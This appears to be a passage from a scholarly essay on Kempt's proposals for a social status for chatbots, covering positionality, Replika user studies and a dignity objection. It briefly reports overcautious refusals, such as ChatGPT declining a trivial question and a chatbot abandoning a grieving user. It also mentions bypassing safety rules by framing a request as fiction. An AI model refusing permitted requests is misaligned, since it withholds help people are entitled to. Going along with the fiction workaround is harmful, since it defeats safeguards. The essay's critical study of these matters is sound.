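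Such labels treat an argument as a symptom of how someone feels about machines. Kempt's two terms don't separate how much people like machines from what they think machines are owed. Bryson would like more people to own robots but denies that robots have any moral standing, so neither word fits her. Birhane and van Dijk are angry at what companies do with machines, which is different from fearing the machines. Someone convinced that a machine could suffer might, out of concern for it, want nobody to build one. "Robophobia" also sounds like "xenophobia", which suggests that machines are victims of prejudice, although a relational approach was supposed to avoid the need to settle whether machines can be victims.

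Kempt's explanation of the conflict is more useful than his names for it. He traces people's fear of humanlike machines to a shortage of social categories. In 1998, Bryson and a co-author similarly attributed both deep moral concern for robots and unreasonable fear of them to uncertainty about what it is to be human. If they are right, a clear status for chatbots ought to calm both sides, though it could also start a new dispute between them, as Sophia's citizenship did.

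## What became of the argument after ChatGPT?

Kempt published a second book on talking machines, *Synthetic Friends*, in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kempt (2022) asks whether a person can be friends with a machine in a philosophically meaningful way. The answer depends on what friendship is, and Kempt thinks that concept, which philosophers formed thousands of years ago, needs another look now that social technology lets people make friends on the other side of the world. He argues that relationships with such "synthetic friends" could contribute to a good life.

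"Synthetic friend" is the kind of label Kempt asked for in 2020, since it gives a machine a social role without presenting it as human. But it is riskier than "pet" because it contains the name of a human relationship. People expect a friend to miss them and keep their secrets, and they can't tell from the word "synthetic" which of these expectations to drop.

### A default role

The question of what chatbots should be allowed to say became urgent in practice after ChatGPT. Kempt addressed it in 2023 with Saskia Nagel, a colleague at Aachen, and Alon Lavie of Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute. They object that developers had come to treat safety as the main or only moral requirement for a chatbot's answers.

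A chatbot can respond badly even when its answer is safe. Suppose a user mentions that she is grieving for her grandmother, and the chatbot ends the conversation to avoid saying anything harmful. People would call a person who did that insensitive. Too much caution can also make a chatbot useless. ChatGPT refused to state the religion of the first "Jewish President of the United States", apparently because of a rule against commenting on presidents' personal features. The safety rules were also easy to get around, since a user could ask for a story in which a character said the forbidden thing.

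Kempt and colleagues want developers to aim for appropriateness instead. An appropriate answer follows the rules of conversation, such as not contradicting oneself, suits the social setting, and meets moral norms that apply in every setting. They admit that this standard also has a weakness. Gore is appropriate in a murder mystery, so a user who invents the right setting can make almost anything appropriate.

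Positionality is meant to fix this by requiring a chatbot to have a default social and conversational position, which it keeps whatever story the user sets up. Google already trained its model LaMDA for "role-consistency", or staying in character once it had a role. Positionality instead concerns the role a chatbot has when nobody has assigned it one, and the roles it should refuse even when asked. A chatbot could then voice a murderer in a novel while keeping its position as a chatbot helping with the novel.

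This helps to settle who is speaking, but does less about how people use the text afterwards. One of the paper's examples is a request to describe the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 through the eyes of a QAnon conspiracy theorist. A novelist might want this description for a character, and a propagandist might want to post it online. A chatbot with an impeccable default role could write the same text for both, and that role would no longer be attached to the text once the propagandist had copied it.

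Kempt and colleagues use positionality to turn the book's proposal for a new status into a demand on developers. They want to "carve out a space" for chatbots in social life, so that people know which norms apply to them. Chatbots could then take part in conversation "as chatbots", whatever their moral status. They cite the 2020 book only briefly, for its warning against projecting human traits onto machines. They explain positionality without the words "domestication" or "pragmacentrism", which suggests that the practical proposal doesn't depend on them.

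The paper also sets aside whether chatbots should be friends or lovers, citing *Synthetic Friends* as part of that separate debate. The two works are hard to combine because in 2023 Kempt wanted to keep chatbots out of positions that humans otherwise occupy, and friend is an obvious example. He could reply that a synthetic friend occupies a new position, but then he would have to explain how that position differs in practice from a human friend's.

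Kempt and colleagues compare the arrival of chatbots to that of cars, which forced the public to renegotiate how to share the street. The comparison is less reassuring than they may have intended, because pedestrians lost much of the street. They do recognize the danger, and suggest that the real alignment problem may lie with companies whose goals conflict with the public's. They want companies to publish the social norms they train into chatbots so that people can debate them. They also propose testing chatbots with "challenge sets", hand-written problems that researchers first used on translation software. The message about the grandmother would make a good test item, because a chatbot's reply could pass a safety check and still fail the test.

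### The second edition

Kempt published a "completely revised and updated" edition of the book in December 2024, which libraries catalogue as Kempt (2025). The contents lists of the two editions correspond roughly as follows.

| First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1. Introduction |
| 2. Methods | 2. Methods |
| 3. Social Relationships | 3. The Social Dimension |
| 4. Conversational Artificial Agents | 4. The Basics of Communicative AI |
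| – | 5. The Tech-Ethics of Large Language Models |
| 5. Chatbots as Social Agents | 6. Artificial Social Agents |
| 6. Social Reverberations | 7. Social Reverberations |
| – | 8. Large Language Models as Relational Technology |
| 7. Conclusion | 9. Conclusions |

Kempt seems to have kept the structure of the argument, retitled three chapters and added two. The publisher kept its description of the book's social consequences. The chapter he had called the core of the book no longer has "chatbots" in its title, so he may now apply its argument more widely. A chapter on the ethics of large language models now comes before his discussion of artificial social agents.

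The title of the eighth chapter raises a problem that hardly existed in 2020. Companies now build many different chatbots on the same language model, which can be a tutor in one app and a girlfriend in another. If relationships determine social place, that place presumably belongs to the tutor or the girlfriend, not to the model behind them. This fits awkwardly with Kempt's earlier view that the software is the intelligent entity, whatever it runs on.

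Other writers have taken little notice of either edition. No academic journal seems to have reviewed the book, and the clearest use of it in later research is Kempt's own. Even *Alignment Is Not Enough*, itself a relational account, leaves Kempt out of its survey of more than a dozen works on machines as moral patients, which begins with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* objects to much of what he recommends without citing him. This neglect doesn't count against the argument, but it means nobody has tested it in print the way critics have tested Gunkel's.

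### When a companion changes

Researchers can still test the book's claims about relationships by studying people who have relationships with chatbots. The companion app Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship*. The same study cites earlier research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, although OpenAI markets it mainly for practical tasks.

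In 2023 Replika's developers made a series of fixes and updates that changed how the companions responded. Neff and Nagy, in *The quasi-domestication of social chatbots*, analysed posts from a popular Reddit community and found that users coped by developing strategies of "re-domestication", or ways of fitting the altered companion back into their lives. They call Replika a "quasi-domesticated" object because its users have to keep doing this. Reddit posts come from people who care enough to write them, so the analysis would miss users who quietly deleted the app. A Harvard Business School study cited in *Alignment Is Not Enough* found that changes to the companions' personality had harmed users' mental health.

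Neff and Nagy use "domestication" in the media scholars' sense, so they neither confirm nor refute Kempt's thesis. But their finding exposes a weakness in his comparison with pets. Unlike a dog's breeder, the company behind Replika can change a companion's temperament with an update, so users can rely on a social label only until the next one. A status for chatbots would therefore have to bind the company as well as inform the user. For example, it might require the company to give notice before changing a companion's character, or to let users keep the old version.

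### What heavy users want from a chatbot

*Digital Companionship*, published in April 2026, is a more direct test. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *She's Like a Person but Better*. The researchers surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom had used their chatbot more than three hours a week for at least a month. They then interviewed 15 people from each group for 45 to 90 minutes.

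In the survey, people ranked sixteen roles according to how they treated their chatbot, with 16 as the highest rank. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest, with an average of 14.2, and Replika users ranked "friend" highest, with 13.0. "Pet", Kempt's favourite precedent, averaged only 5.4 in both groups, though he offered pets as an example of a separate category and never claimed that chatbots were pets. "Other" averaged even less, at 4.1 for ChatGPT and 4.7 for Replika. Users who badly missed a category might have ranked "other" higher, but it is hard to choose a category that nobody has named, and Kempt would say that they chose "friend" because nothing better was available.

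People also used chatbots in more than one role. About half of the Replika users interviewed also used it for practical tasks, such as help with writing. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. About a third of the ChatGPT users found emotional support in a program they had started using for work or information. A single fixed role would not suit these users. Positionality can accommodate them if the default role is fairly thin, and if a chatbot that acts as a counsellor for an evening also takes on some of a counsellor's duties.

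The interviews suggest several reasons why attached users stopped at "bounded personhood". Some said they were not ready to grant human status to something non-human, and others feared becoming dependent. The boundary is also convenient, because a user who does not treat a companion as a person can still switch it off.

During a conversation about unconditional love, one woman asked her Replika whether it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a holiday of a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness and then erased the conversation from its memory, which nobody can do to a husband or a dog. As Kempt predicted, the existing categories do seem to fit such a relationship badly. But the misfit comes largely from the user's power over the companion, and Kempt had worried more about uncertainty over who is speaking.

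The interviews support Kempt more clearly on the harm of having no accepted category. About a third of the interviewees reported negative consequences, including shame about their relationship with the chatbot. One man would not tell his family about his Replika because they "would think I am crazy". A recognised status might spare him some of this. But it would also help companies sell companions, and the interviewees had reasons for caution. A Replika produced sexual violence in a role-play with one woman, which gave her nightmares. She excused the companion itself and blamed "the programming and the app around them", which is the reverse of what Bryson feared.

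Attachment did not determine what people thought they owed a chatbot, either. About half of those interviewed saw rights for AI mainly as a way to protect people. One man said he was polite to ChatGPT for his own sake, because otherwise he would end up mistreating real people, which is close to Kant's argument about the old dog. Of those surveyed, 28 per cent of Replika users and 9 per cent of ChatGPT users believed that some AI was already sentient.

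These users were unusually committed, recruited partly from online groups devoted to the two chatbots, and their average ages were 39 for Replika and 32 for ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed them only once, and people who already believed in machine minds may have been drawn to Replika, so the study can't show that using it changed their views. The study also didn't test Kempt's prediction directly, which would mean offering users a new category and seeing whether it helped.

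### Dignity

*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* suggests that the woman's plea for forgiveness is more troubling than her loneliness. Jan-Willem van der Rijt, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Bram Vaassen, philosophers at Umeå University in Sweden, base their objection on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of respect. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move, without appealing to his kindness or arguing that the world would be better with less pain. When you do, you claim the standing to make demands of him, and you credit him with the ability to understand them and to make demands of you.

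Respect of this kind has to be mutual. The three philosophers regard granting it to a thing that can't return it as a form of submission, because the person accepts an authority over herself and gets none in return. They recall the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's opinions would have been humiliated, even though the horse intended no insult. A chatbot is worse in one way, because its fluent replies make the respect look mutual.

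The objection doesn't apply to plain commands, such as asking a chatbot for the weather in Oslo. It does apply to asking a chatbot to rearrange your week without neglecting your friends, because somebody has to judge what counts as neglect. Complaints to a chatbot are also a problem, since a person who complains wants a sincere acknowledgement as well as a refund. Advice is a more serious problem, and companionship is the most serious. The philosophers accept that chatbot companions may relieve loneliness, but they think that putting one's interests above one's dignity is a failure of self-respect. In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) pursue a related worry about dehumanisation, also using Replika.

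Mutual respect is too strict a test for ordinary courtesy. Parents say "please" and "thank you" to babies, who can't return moral respect, and nobody thinks the parents have debased themselves. Babies will grow into people who can return it, but the parents would be right to speak gently even if they never did. Asking for advice doesn't always confer authority either, since people can consult a horoscope without feeling bound to follow it. The objection is more convincing when someone defers to a chatbot's judgement or begs it for something that only a person can give.

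*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* suggests, through its treatment of pets, that a separate status for chatbots could avoid the problem. Van der Rijt and his colleagues criticise an owner who gives up saving for retirement to buy luxury pet food, and owners who insist that their dog deserves a place at the table and the same three courses as the guests, but they do not object to treating a dog as a dog. By the same reasoning, people could treat a chatbot as a chatbot without losing dignity, if its role gave it no moral authority over them. Both sides also want developers to stop making chatbots imitate people.

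Kempt and colleagues disagree with van der Rijt and his colleagues about what a chatbot should do when a user behaves badly. Kempt's group thinks it would be morally inappropriate for a chatbot to let a racist remark pass, so they want it to object. But such an objection is a moral demand, and on Darwall's account only a member of the moral community can make one. When someone pressed Microsoft's Copilot for an offensive joke, it answered that "it's important to consider the impact" jokes can have. For Kempt this is roughly good conduct. Van der Rijt's group counts it among the outputs that look like value judgements but come from something unable to make them.

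A chatbot could avoid the difficulty by refusing requests on its maker's behalf. The three philosophers note that nobody feels demeaned by the instructions on a cash machine, because everyone can see that they come from somewhere other than the machine. A user who disliked the refusal could take it up with the company, whose staff can give reasons and can be wrong. This would be a small concession for Kempt in customer service, but it would make the chatbot less of a participant in conversation than he wants.

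It would not help with companions, because a user can't get affection in the maker's name, and a companion that kept reminding people of the company behind it would soon lose its appeal. Someone who wants a synthetic friend has to either stop expecting a friend to care back or pretend that it does. Some users pretend knowingly. One divorced man, who considers himself married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, called their world "make-believe". Van der Rijt and his colleagues still object, because companies market companions as real sources of friendship and the illusion can affect even people who know better. That is a good reason to change how companies design and sell companions, but it is less clear that the man has failed to respect himself.
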